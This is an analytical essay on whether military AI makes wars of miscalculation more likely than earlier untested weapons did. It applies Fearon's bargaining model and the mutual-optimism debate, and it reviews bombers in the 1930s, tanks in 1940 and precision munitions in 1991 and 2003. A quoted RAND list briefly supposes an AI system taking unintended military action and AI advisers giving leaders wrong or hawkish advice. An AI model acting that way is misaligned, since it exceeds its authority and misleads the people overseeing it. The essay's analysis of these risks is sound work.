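# Why military AI differs from earlier untested weapons, and whether the difference makes miscalculation more likely

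## How a mistaken belief about a weapon can lead to war

Military artificial intelligence is software, most of it produced by machine learning, that armed forces use to pick out targets, steer drones and missiles, sort intelligence and advise commanders. Much of it has not been used against an enemy who has had time to adapt to it. Governments likewise had to judge older weapons, such as the bomber and the tank, before any large war had shown what those weapons could do. They often judged wrongly, and sometimes they went to war, or avoided it, because of the mistake. Analysts now use that history to predict how military AI will affect the risk of war, and they disagree about whether AI repeats the old pattern or makes it worse.

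An *untested weapon* is one that no one has yet used on a large scale against an enemy able to adapt to it. A weapon that did well on a test range can still be untested, because a test range has no opponent who jams the radio link or changes tactics. A *miscalculation* is a decision to fight, escalate or stand firm that rests on a wrong estimate of either side's strength or of what the other side is doing. Many lost wars fall outside this definition. For example, a government that correctly estimates its chance of winning at one in three, then fights and loses, has gambled without miscalculating.

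A government that overrates its tanks may bargain harder and get its way without fighting, so it isn't obvious why a wrong estimate should lead to war. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation, and most later arguments about untested weapons use its terms.

### Why a settlement should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when fighting brings losses to both sides. Both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to the same division of whatever they fought over. Fearon argued that several familiar explanations do not answer this question. For instance, the lack of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would accept the losses of war to get something it could get by negotiation.

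His model has two states, A and B, that dispute something divisible, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*, and each bears a cost. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 15. If both sides give A a 50% chance of winning, each expects 50 from war, less the cost of 15, which leaves 35. A will therefore accept any settlement that gives it more than 35, and B will accept any settlement that gives A less than 65, since B then gets more than 35. The settlements between those two figures, which both sides prefer to war, form the *bargaining range*. The range exists because war is costly, and its width, 30, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

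Fearon needed three assumptions to show that such a range always exists. The two governments must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And what they are disputing must be divisible, or one side must be able to compensate the other with money or a concession elsewhere. He didn't think any of these was very demanding, though he allowed that Hitler might have been an exception to the second.

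Now suppose the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning. A puts it at 70% and B puts it at 30%. A expects 70 from war, minus the 15 it would lose by fighting, so it won't accept less than 55. B thinks its own chance is 70%, so it also expects 55 from war and will let A have at most 45. No deal satisfies both, even though war is as wasteful as before.

The general rule is short. Write *p*A for A's estimate of its own chance of winning, *p*B for B's estimate of that same chance, *c*A and *c*B for the costs, and *V* for the value of the stakes. Bargaining fails when

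*p*A − *p*B > (*c*A + *c*B) / *V*.

No settlement is acceptable to both governments once the gap between their estimates exceeds the combined costs of war divided by the stakes. Here the costs total 30 and the stakes are 100, so the governments can settle if their estimates differ by up to 30 percentage points, but they differ by 40. If A had put its own chance of winning at 60% and B had put A's chance at 40%, A would have demanded at least 45 and B would have conceded up to 55, so both would have accepted any settlement in that range.

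Under this rule, a mistaken belief about a weapon threatens peace when it makes a side overestimate its own chances of winning. A deal can become impossible even when only one side expects to win. If A puts its chance of winning at 50% and B puts A's chance at only 15%, the 35-point gap leaves no bargaining range. When both sides are too pessimistic, they can still reach a deal. If A puts its chance at 30% and B puts A's chance at 70%, both would accept any settlement that gives A between 15 and 85.

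When war is less costly, a smaller disagreement can lead to it. If the cost falls to 5 a side, a disagreement of more than 10 points is enough to rule out a deal. AI could lower the cost because a force that sends machines forward risks fewer of its own people. Lindsay (2024), a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out in his response paper *The More Dismal Science* that if AI lowers the costs of war for both sides, the range of deals they would both accept must shrink. He does not think it will lower them reliably. Better automation also raises the damage that each side can inflict, which widens the range, and in Ukraine both armies have suffered heavy losses in a war of attrition fought with drones.

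### What keeps governments from finding it

If a settlement always exists when the two sides agree on the odds, why would they disagree? Fearon gave three reasons. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric. Analysts in different countries may draw different conclusions from the same new technologies and tactics, because these are too complicated for anyone to work out fully. Or one side may know something the other does not about its own forces, plans or willingness to endure a long war. Fearon argued that only this last reason, *private information*, can make two governments that both reason perfectly disagree. He relied on an argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should assign it the same probability.

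Private information alone does not fully explain war, because each government could tell the other what it knows. But each also has a reason to lie. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it because a weapon that relies on surprise is less effective once announced. Fearon showed how such incentives can make a government's statements uninformative. Suppose B could declare which interests it would fight for, and A adjusted its demands in response. B would always make the declaration that produced the smallest demand, whatever its true intentions. Knowing this, A would learn nothing from the declaration and would not change its demand.

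In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German government took this as a bluff. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To make a warning credible, a government has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public, and such steps can themselves raise the danger of war.

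Fearon's example of a misjudged army is closer to the subject of untested weapons. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates could not both be right. Japan had private information. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew much better than any European power except Britain how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had hardly fought. Most historians who have examined the case think the Japanese cabinet would have compromised. But Japan could not just announce that its army was good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and the Tsar's advisers kept refusing concessions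 to a country they thought would not dare to attack.

Governments that agree about the current balance of power may still fail to settle if they expect it to shift. In the earlier example, both sides give A a 50% chance of winning the territory worth 100 today. Both also know that A will field a new weapon next year that raises its chance to 90%. A could then leave B with almost nothing, because B would expect a net loss from fighting. B expects 35 from fighting now. A would promise B 40 permanently, and B would accept, but nothing will hold A to the promise next year. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) centred his account of war on such problems and argued that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. His condition for war is that the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by staying at peace.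 Debs (2024) restates it in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*. The example meets the condition, because the shift is 40 points and peace saves 30.

No one in this story has made a mistake, but the war would be a miscalculation if B were wrong about what A's weapon will do next year. Much of the recent writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, centers on this kind of mistake. The essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that war to stop a rival from getting AGI first should be unlikely, because decisive victory between great powers would stay extremely difficult even for a side advised by a perfect intelligence. That conclusion holds only to the extent that policymakers share this view. A government convinced that its rival was a year from a weapon it could not counter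 would have B's reasons to attack, whether or not the weapon could do what the government feared.

### When neither side knows

In the cases so far, at least one side has known something about the weapon. With a new weapon, it is quite possible that neither side knows how well it will work, including the side that owns it. This condition is called *shared ignorance*. In the bargaining model, it is not the most dangerous condition, contrary to intuition.

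Suppose B has a new weapon that may prove excellent or nearly useless. If it is excellent, B wins 70% of the time, and if it is useless, 30%. Both governments think the two cases are equally likely, so both put B's chance of winning at 50%, and any split that gives B between 35% and 65% is still better for both sides than war. If the weapon instead guaranteed either victory or defeat, with equal probability, B's average chance would still be 50% and the range would stay the same. The range is wider if the leaders dislike risk. An opaque weapon therefore need not cause a war, as long as both sides expect the same odds from it.

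*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a weak point in that peace. In the model, a state can pay to learn its own strength, such as by testing a weapon or holding an exercise, and its opponent cannot see whether it has done so. One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other accepts it or fights.

The 30-or-70 weapon gives a simplified version of their result. If A believes that B knows no more than A does, it offers B 35, the least that B will accept. But that offer leaves B indifferent between peace and war, which is when information is most valuable to B. Half the time, a secret test would show that the weapon is strong, and war would then be worth 55 to B, 20 more than the offer. The test is therefore worth 10 to B on average, so A's offer gives B a reason to run it.

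Suppose next that B has tested its weapon, and A knows this but not the result. A can offer B 55, which B accepts whether or not the weapon works, and keep 45. Or A can offer 15, which B accepts only if the weapon has failed. Half the time the weapon has failed and A keeps 85. The other half, B is strong and fights, and war is worth 15 to A. The lower offer therefore gives A 50 on average, which is more than 45, so A makes it and war follows half the time. If each side instead lost 25 by fighting, the safe offer would be worth 55 to A and the lower offer 50, so A would make the safe offer and there would be no war.

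War can also start by accident. If A wrongly guesses that B has tested its weapon, A may offer 15 to a government that still thinks war is worth 35, and the offer fails even though neither side had a secret to keep. This is why Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk of war is highest when testing is moderately expensive. B is then likely to test but not certain to, so A cannot tell which opponent it faces. When testing is very expensive, no one learns and peace holds, and when it is very cheap, everyone learns and some wars follow.

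Gibilisco and colleagues also found that more uncertainty can bring more peace, but only when the uncertainty is large and mainly concerns how much war would hurt the side that is learning, not who would win. A government may then discover that war would hurt it more than it had supposed and accept a poor offer that it would otherwise have rejected. More uncertainty about relative strength leads to more war. They point to work by Tchaouchev (2025) on fifteenth-century cannon that fits this last case, where doubt about what the guns could do fuelled conflict and battlefield demonstrations reduced it.

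Most of what worries analysts about military AI falls into the more troubling of these two categories, because software that recognises targets or coordinates drones matters mainly by changing who wins. Some of it concerns private costs, as when a government learns how many of its own soldiers a robotic force would spare.

Uncertainty about military AI could also make war less likely by making leaders more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) observes that arguments for AI as a source of nuclear danger usually make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty affects decisions. One could as plausibly assume that leaders who distrust the new systems will be more careful about where they use them. He notes that the evidence is nascent at best. In the bargaining model, these cautious leaders are the ones who tend to underestimate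 their chances in war, which widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

Uncertainty is dangerous when both sides respond to it by assuming the best about themselves. *Mutual optimism* means that each side rates its own chances so highly that the two estimates cannot both be right. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the idea famous with the remark, which Fearon quotes, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Donald Wittman gave it a more formal treatment in 1979, and Alastair Smith and Allan Stam extended it in 2004 with a model in which the two sides may start from different beliefs even if neither has private information. The war then ends when battles have brought their estimates close enough together for a deal.

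Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, replied that the intuition fails once we consider what rational leaders would infer from each other's behaviour. They began with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point from the lower, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose Alice rolls a 4, which is good enough to play against a random opponent. But Bob will play only if his own number is at least a 4, so the best she can hope for is a tie, and she should decline. Bob can reason the same way, so neither plays with a 4. Then a 5 is no longer good enough, since anyone still willing to play holds a 5 or a 6. Two players who agreed only with sixes would always tie and pay the fee for nothing, so the game never takes place.

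The same argument applies to war if secret reports on the quality of each side's troops take the place of the dice. The other side's readiness to fight is evidence that its report was good, and a leader who takes this into account will settle. Fey and Ramsay proved this result for any situation in which war occurs only if both sides choose it and either side can settle instead. They extended it to leaders who process information badly in certain ways, and identified conditions without which such wars could still occur.

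In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) disputed the second requirement, that either side can always opt for a settlement. This would let a government impose peace terms on an opponent who would rather fight, which no actual government can do. In the standard model, where one side makes an offer and the other may reject it, they found that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. By their definition, the side making the offer is optimistic when it thinks a strong opponent is sufficiently unlikely, and the side receiving it is optimistic when it is in fact strong.

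Their threshold fits the example above. With a weapon worth either 30% or 70% and costs of 15 a side, A gambles on the low offer as long as it puts the chance of a strong B below four in seven, or about 57%, so it gambles at even odds. The example also shows that a gap above the limit makes war unavoidable, but war is still possible below it. A strong B gives itself 70% and A gives B 50%, so the gap is 20 points, well inside the 30 that the costs allow. A deal existed, but A missed it by trying for a better one.

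Fey and Ramsay (2011) held to their position in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They argued that where either side can start a war alone, wars can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism without war. The disagreement is partly over words, since the two pairs of scholars define optimism and choosing war differently. Debs has since suggested how rational leaders on both sides might be optimistic when more than one thing is uncertain. In his model, the stronger country hopes that its enemy lacks the means to survive the first battle, while the weaker one hopes that its enemy lacks the will to fight on after it. He illustrates this with the Pacific War of 1941–45.

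When Alice and Bob bet on a die, both know that it has six faces and that each is equally likely, so each can draw inferences from the other's willingness to play. Two general staffs have no such common starting point when they assess a weapon that nobody has used in a real war. If Alice thinks the dice favour her and Bob thinks they favour him, Alice will take Bob's eagerness to play only as a sign that he is mistaken. Smith and Stam's model allows for this kind of disagreement, and it is the second item on Fearon's list, in which analysts study the same technology and reach different conclusions. Fearon set it aside as falling short of full rationality. That was reasonable in an article about what fully rational states would do, but it is a poor reason to ignore such disagreement when asking how actual ministries will judge a new weapon.

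### The case that AI is harder to judge

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the American think tank New America who writes on military technology, argues that the power of AI is harder to estimate than that of traditional weapons (*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, AI Frontiers, June 2026). Analysts can count ships, tanks and planes and use physics to work out what they can do. With AI, they can estimate a rival's data centre capacity but little else. Experts dispute whether the tests developers use to score models are reliable, and even a perfect score would not show how a model would perform in battle.

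Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach the same view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which considers more advanced systems. They write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," and that governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers, a problem with no good parallel among tanks. Citing Fearon, they argue that two sides can then go to war, each thinking its chances are good.

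Five features of military AI might make it harder to judge than earlier weapons. A software update can change what a system does without changing its appearance. A system's own users often cannot predict how it will perform in conditions unlike those it learned from. Developers do much of their testing in simulation, so confidence in the system depends on confidence in the simulator. Copying and cheap components can spread a capability to other armed forces, and to armed groups, much faster than shipyards or aircraft factories could. Automated systems on opposing sides can also react to each other faster than people can review what is happening.

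Singer writes that opposing military AIs will probably first meet in a live crisis "where miscalculation is almost certain." The bargaining model does not support that near certainty. If two governments find AI equally baffling and admit it, they have the same range of possible settlements as before. Difficulty in assessing AI becomes dangerous when each government overrates its own chances, or when one learns something in secret. Lindsay applied the model to military AI factor by factor and concluded that AI can affect the power to win, the costs of war, the demands and the uncertainty all at once, and that there is no general way to say which effect prevails. He did find that deterrence is more likely to fail if AI makes a state stronger while secrecy keeps rivals from seeing it.

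The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has published a more sceptical assessment. Four of its researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under the title "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't." RAND summarises the six pathways as follows:

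- AI shifts the balance of power and persuades leaders that they have a new opening for aggression.
- Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining a large advantage.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, and so lowers the barrier to starting one.
- Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to turn frustration outward.
- An AI system takes military action that no one intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

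Several of these correspond closely to parts of the bargaining model. The second is the commitment problem, and the third is that the bargaining range narrows when governments expect to lose less by fighting. The first is a shift in power, which should lead to concessions rather than war if both governments see the same shift. It becomes dangerous mainly when they see different shifts. The fourth falls outside the model because it concerns leaders who gain from a war that harms their country. Only the last two describe miscalculation directly, and in the last the error is in the government's own advice, where it would be hard to notice.

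The RAND researchers judge that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders have usually managed crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. Nuclear deterrence fits the model because nuclear weapons would make a great-power war so destructive that two governments could disagree wildly about each other's AI and still prefer almost any settlement to fighting. This protection is weaker where war would be less destructive, as in wars between smaller states or limited clashes that neither side expects to turn nuclear.

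Singer contrasts AI with weapons that analysts can count, such as bombers and missiles, but his own examples of dangerous misjudgment include the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. Another of his examples is the mistaken belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, although the general staffs knew the numbers and physics of these weapons well. In February 2022, most analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. As Debs notes, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by one widely used index. Analysts could count what each side had, but they misjudged what it would do in a war. If AI is harder to judge than a tank, its performance in war must also be harder to predict, and analysts have already been poor at predicting how tanks will perform.

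## Bombers, tanks and precision munitions before and after their first major use

In the Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon traces many misjudgments of this kind to aggressors who attack because they expect a quick and fairly easy victory. That expectation often rests partly on a new technology that they think they have mastered before their enemy. He fears that AI could encourage the same expectation. Because AI speeds up fighting and helps with attacks on command networks, a government might believe that it could cut off an enemy's leadership at the outset.

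His earliest example is Germany, which in 1914 trusted its railways, industry and the Schlieffen Plan to beat France quickly before it turned on Russia. The war lasted four years and killed about ten million people. In Vietnam, the United States expected helicopters and heavy bombing to defeat the Viet Cong. In 2003, the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk." Vladimir Putin may have expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as easily as the seizure of Crimea in 2014.

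The list supports O'Hanlon's warning about overconfidence better than his point about technology. Europe's armies had used railways for decades by 1914, and on his own account Putin may have been misled by an earlier easy success. To see what an untested weapon does to people's judgment, it helps to follow particular weapons from before their first major use to after it. The bomber, the tank and the precision-guided munition, a bomb or missile that can be steered onto its target, are good cases because each had a long period of forecasts followed by a large war. Five questions, one for each feature said to set AI apart, make the comparison possible:

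- Did the weapon stay the same between its tests and its use in war?
- Did its owner know how well it would perform?
- Could rivals watch the tests?
- How fast did others copy it?
- How fast could an error about it become a battle?

### The bomber

Air forces had been dropping bombs for a quarter of a century before the Second World War. *The Blitz Companion* dates modern air warfare from Italy's campaign in Libya in 1911, and its timeline also lists German raids on Britain and France from 1915 to 1918 and the bombing of Guernica and of China in 1937. But nobody had yet bombed a great power's cities heavily for weeks. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet and the American Billy Mitchell believed that such an attack would soon terrorise a population into giving up. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through."

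*The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official account of Britain's wartime social services (1950), traces the history of the casualty rate that British officials used to plan for air raids. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed, based on the raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties, counting killed and injured together. Each time the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage an enemy could drop, officials multiplied the new figure by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty had come from.

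That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, tried to work out how much compensation the state might owe victims of air attack. It assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties a ton, those totals imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

After raids on Barcelona in March 1938 reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, the department in charge of air raid precautions raised its estimate to 72 casualties a ton. It had no good figures on how badly the survivors were hurt, so it split them arbitrarily between serious and slight injuries. Officials used these rates to plan in detail. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between one million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have required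 twenty million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

Planners also expected panic. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control the crowds leaving the city, and a committee of psychiatrists suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found hardly any sign that the fear of collapsing morale was based on much besides instinct. One of the few facts behind it was that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in the Underground on one occasion in February 1918. Officials took this as a sign of panic, although it may have been a sensible response to an air raid.

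Titmuss reports in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, that about 60,000 civilians in Britain were killed in the whole war, another 86,000 were seriously injured and 149,000 were slightly injured. Five years of attack, including flying bombs and rockets, killed a tenth of the number the committee had expected to die in sixty days. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, roughly twice the weight the sixty-day forecast implies, but spread them over years and across much of the country.

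The predicted casualty rate was also wrong. In London and other large cities in 1940–41, a ton of bombs caused between fifteen and twenty casualties, about a third of the 1924 figure. Planners had also thought that Germany might drop close to 10,000 tons on London in a fortnight, but piloted aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war.

Titmuss blamed uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research into the effects of high explosive, and a general overestimate of German air power. He allowed that government precautions may partly explain why fewer people died than forecast. Officials had provided shelters and evacuation partly because they feared so many deaths, so the forecast itself may have helped to reduce the toll. The planners also underestimated the damage each ton would do to housing, and the scale of homelessness surprised the authorities when the raids came.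 On average, a ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed ten houses and made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable, and for every civilian killed, thirty-five were bombed out of their homes.

The forecast may have influenced policy. In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Winston Churchill, whom Titmuss quotes, wrote that any thought of a quarrel with Hitler made ministers picture "ruin and slaughter" in the capital. Churchill had opposed the agreement, so he was not a neutral witness, though this remark partly excuses the ministers. Titmuss's files show that officials were worrying that autumn that London had too few soldiers and police to keep order under attack.

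Britain might not have fought in 1938 even if ministers had known the true casualty rate, because rearmament was unfinished and some ministers thought the German claim had merit. But fear of bombing made war look much deadlier for British civilians than it would have been, and so made a concession look better. In the bargaining model, a government that overestimates its losses in a war tends to keep the peace on worse terms. The Czechoslovaks suffered most from the terms agreed in 1938, and the peace lasted eleven months.

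Governments misjudged their own bombers as well. Photographs taken from British aircraft in the summer of 1941 showed that only about one in three crews that reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers changed greatly between 1918 and 1940, but the change took two decades and rivals could largely see it. An air force could reach an enemy capital within hours of an order, so the British expected the worst at the very start of a war. The mistaken rate stood from 1924 until German bombs disproved it in 1940, which gave officials plenty of time to check it.

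### Tanks in 1940

Tank numbers were a poor guide to the outcome of Germany's attack in the west in the spring of 1940. Germany had about 2,400 tanks, while France alone had more than 3,300, and the Allies had nearly twice as many guns as the Germans. But the Germans massed their tanks and supported them closely with aircraft and motorised infantry. Near Sedan, on the Meuse, they brought 771 tanks against about 300 French ones and broke through within a few days. France was out of the war in six weeks. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz distinguishes the first use of the tank, in the First World War, from the Germans' effective combination of arms in the Second. He argues that how armed forces use a technology matters more than who invents it. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy at first valued carriers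 mainly for the planes that spotted targets for its battleships, while the United States and Japan saw that a carrier could strike on its own.

The French had eight months to study how Germany fought after it overran Poland in five weeks in the autumn of 1939. The Germans were also unsure of the result, and several senior generals doubted that armour could force a crossing of the Meuse before the infantry and heavy artillery arrived. Tanks themselves had spread quickly. Britain first sent them into battle in September 1916, and France, which had developed the idea independently, had its own in action the following spring. The way of fighting that made them decisive took more than twenty years to develop, but once the battle began, an army that had misjudged it had only days to recover.

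### Precision munitions in 1991 and 2003

American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and by the late 1970s Soviet military writers were arguing that new technology would transform war, as *Officer Attitudes toward the Revolution in Military Affairs* recounts. So precision weapons were neither new nor secret when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but no one had seen the United States use them together with stealth aircraft and modern sensors in a large war.

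Most published forecasts of the Gulf War were grim. Just after the fighting, the Los Angeles Times (1991) described the prediction of fierce Iraqi resistance and thousands of allied dead and wounded as "almost universal." The defence consultant Edward Luttwak had told Congress that thousands would die and had called a ground assault on the Iraqi lines "madness." Some estimates were much higher, including a Reuters report, cited in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), that put potential casualties at 100,000. The institute notes that a figure of 30,000 killed was typical of some of the discussion at the time. It also writes that the human cost became an issue for President George H. W. Bush and influenced strategic and military decisions.

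Just under 400 Americans died in the Gulf War, about 150 of them by direct enemy action, according to O'Hanlon in Brookings' *Counting Casualties*. Even a forecast of 3,000 dead would have been too high by a factor of seven, or twenty counting only those killed by the enemy. The British in the 1930s had overrated the bombers they feared, whereas American forecasters in 1990 overrated the Iraqi army and may have underrated their own side's weapons. If Saddam Hussein also expected heavy American losses, he had a reason to stay in Kuwait and treat the threat of an American attack as a bluff.

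After the war, officials and manufacturers instead overstated the weapons' performance, describing a nearly flawless air campaign. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, checked their claims against the records in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). The Department of Defense had reported that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with 80% of the bombs they dropped. GAO found that planners could count on the aircraft to release a bomb on only 75% of scheduled missions, which lowers the 80% to 60%. It also found that about a third of the reported hits lacked corroboration or conflicted with other data, and excluding those leaves 40%. GAO estimated that a planned F-117 strike had between a 41% and a 60% chance of hitting its target, which it still called highly effective.

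Texas Instruments, which made the guidance system for the most advanced laser-guided bomb, advertised it as "one target, one bomb." In a GAO sample of twenty targets, each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. Clouds, smoke, dust and humidity blinded sensors that manufacturers had described as working in any weather. Pilots also flew higher to stay out of reach of anti-aircraft guns, which made their bombing less accurate. Coalition aircraft spent much of the war hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without one confirmed kill.

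The Air Force's supporters objected. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on the summary GAO released in July 1996, complained that GAO had given the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs performed no better than older, cheaper weapons. GAO's full report is more favourable to the new weapons than that impression. It acknowledges that hitting a small target clearly took fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones, and it calls the war perhaps the most successful the United States fought in the twentieth century. Many of the military's claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted, because intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets.

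The United States was still unsure how well its own weapons performed six years after a war in which it had used thousands of them. One cause is organisational. As a guest observed in *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview about military innovation, "Nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems." This gives officials an incentive to exaggerate what their own weapons can do. British civil defence planners had an incentive to exaggerate what an enemy's weapons could do, because they would have been blamed for preparing for too few casualties. Exaggeration makes a weapon's owner bolder and its likely victim more cautious, so it can raise or lower the risk of war.

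By 2003 the United States had much more experience with precision weapons, and the weapons did about what their advocates expected. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks. About 140 Americans had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. But the Bush administration's hope of an easy war also depended on what would follow the invasion, and by the end of 2011 roughly 4,500 Americans had died. Guided bombs could destroy a government's headquarters and its tanks, but they were much less useful against insurgents who lived among the population.

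The table sets out the answers for all three weapons.

| Question | Bombers | Tanks | Precision munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same between test and war? | No, but they changed over two decades | Machines improved gradually; tactics changed most | Largely, but height and weather reduced accuracy |
| Did the owner know its performance? | No; most British crews missed by miles in 1941 | Partly; German generals disagreed | Partly; officials overstated it even after 1991 |
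| Could rivals watch? | Yes, in Spain and China, but they misread the evidence | Yes, in Poland in 1939 | Yes, in Vietnam and then in 1991 |
| How fast did others copy it? | Within a few years | Machines within a year, methods in about twenty | Over several decades |
| How fast could an error become a battle? | Hours to attack, but years to correct the estimate | Days | Months of build-up, then days |

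The second row matters most for the comparison with AI. In all three cases, the owner did not know well how its weapon would perform, so such ignorance cannot by itself set AI apart. The weapons changed slowly, and rivals could generally see the changes. The Patriot air defence missile was an early exception, because the US Army revised its software during the 1991 war.

These weapons differed most in how quickly other armed forces copied them. According to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*'s review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Precision strike is expensive and requires extensive reorganisation, because a guided bomb is of little use without sensors to find targets and networks to pass on their location. Even so, many observers in the early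 1990s expected it to spread rapidly, according to *Precision Strike*, published by the Washington research organisation CSBA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that precision guidance is about fifty years old and has only now become available to essentially any country.

### What a first major use teaches

The *demonstration point* is the event, usually a battle, after which observers broadly agree on what a weapon can do. The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is a clear example. Carrier aircraft decided the battle while the opposing fleets stayed out of gun range, and Wirtz notes in Military Strategy Magazine that the US Navy afterwards ended its battleship programme. Thirty years of experiments with carrier aviation had not settled the argument between admirals who believed in carriers and those who believed in battleships.

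In the bargaining model, a demonstration point should reduce the risk of war because it brings the two sides' estimates closer together. But observers can agree on a lesson that is partly false, and the 1991 Gulf War is the best example. The historian Carter Malkasian writes that the war created a widespread belief that the United States was going through a "Revolution in Military Affairs," a lasting change in warfare brought about by precision, sensors and computer networks. Tsukamoto writes in *The Gulf War as a Harbinger of a Revolution in Military Affairs* that Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon's long-range assessment office, did perhaps more than anyone to spread the idea that the war had begun this revolution. The Defense Department's main post-Cold War review of its forces cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the war as a reason for what it chose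 to buy.

That lesson was partly true. F-117 stealth aircraft had flown over Baghdad without loss, and a single laser-guided bomb could do what had once taken many unguided ones. But 92% of the munitions the coalition used were unguided, and GAO doubted that the campaign could have achieved the same results without them. It was also unclear whether stealth explained why no F-117s were lost. They flew only at night and at medium height, where few aircraft of any kind were hit. GAO calculated from the overall casualty rate that any type of aircraft flying so few missions would most probably have had no losses.

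Conditions were also unusually favorable. The coalition had almost six months to prepare and fought over desert that mostly suited air attack. Iraq made little or no use of electronic countermeasures and put up almost no resistance in the air. In this respect the war was a poor test, because the enemy hardly adapted. The political scientist John Mueller writes in *The Perfect Enemy* that well-known accounts of the victory paid almost no attention to the poor morale of Iraq's soldiers. The same weapons may be much less effective against troops who want to fight.

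Germany also drew too strong a lesson from its victory in 1940. France was a major power with a large army, so its collapse seemed to prove that German methods would work against anyone. O'Hanlon writes that the victory gave Hitler such pride in German technology and fighting skill that he expected rapid success against the Soviet Union in 1941 and sent his troops deep into the country without winter coats. The tank was no longer untested by then, but Hitler wrongly assumed that what had worked in France in six weeks would work against an enemy with far more land and men.

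### The selection problem

People remember the weapons that misled leaders and forget the ones that performed roughly as expected. Suppose a hundred new weapons enter service and ten of them lead a government into a serious mistake. If historians write about all ten but only about five of the others, two-thirds of the weapons a reader encounters will have led to a serious mistake, although the true share is one in ten. O'Hanlon's list has this weakness because he starts with wars that went badly and looks back for the belief that preceded them. He concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen. He leaves out governments that considered a new weapon, decided it would not win the war for them and stayed at peace, because such decisions leave no battle to study.

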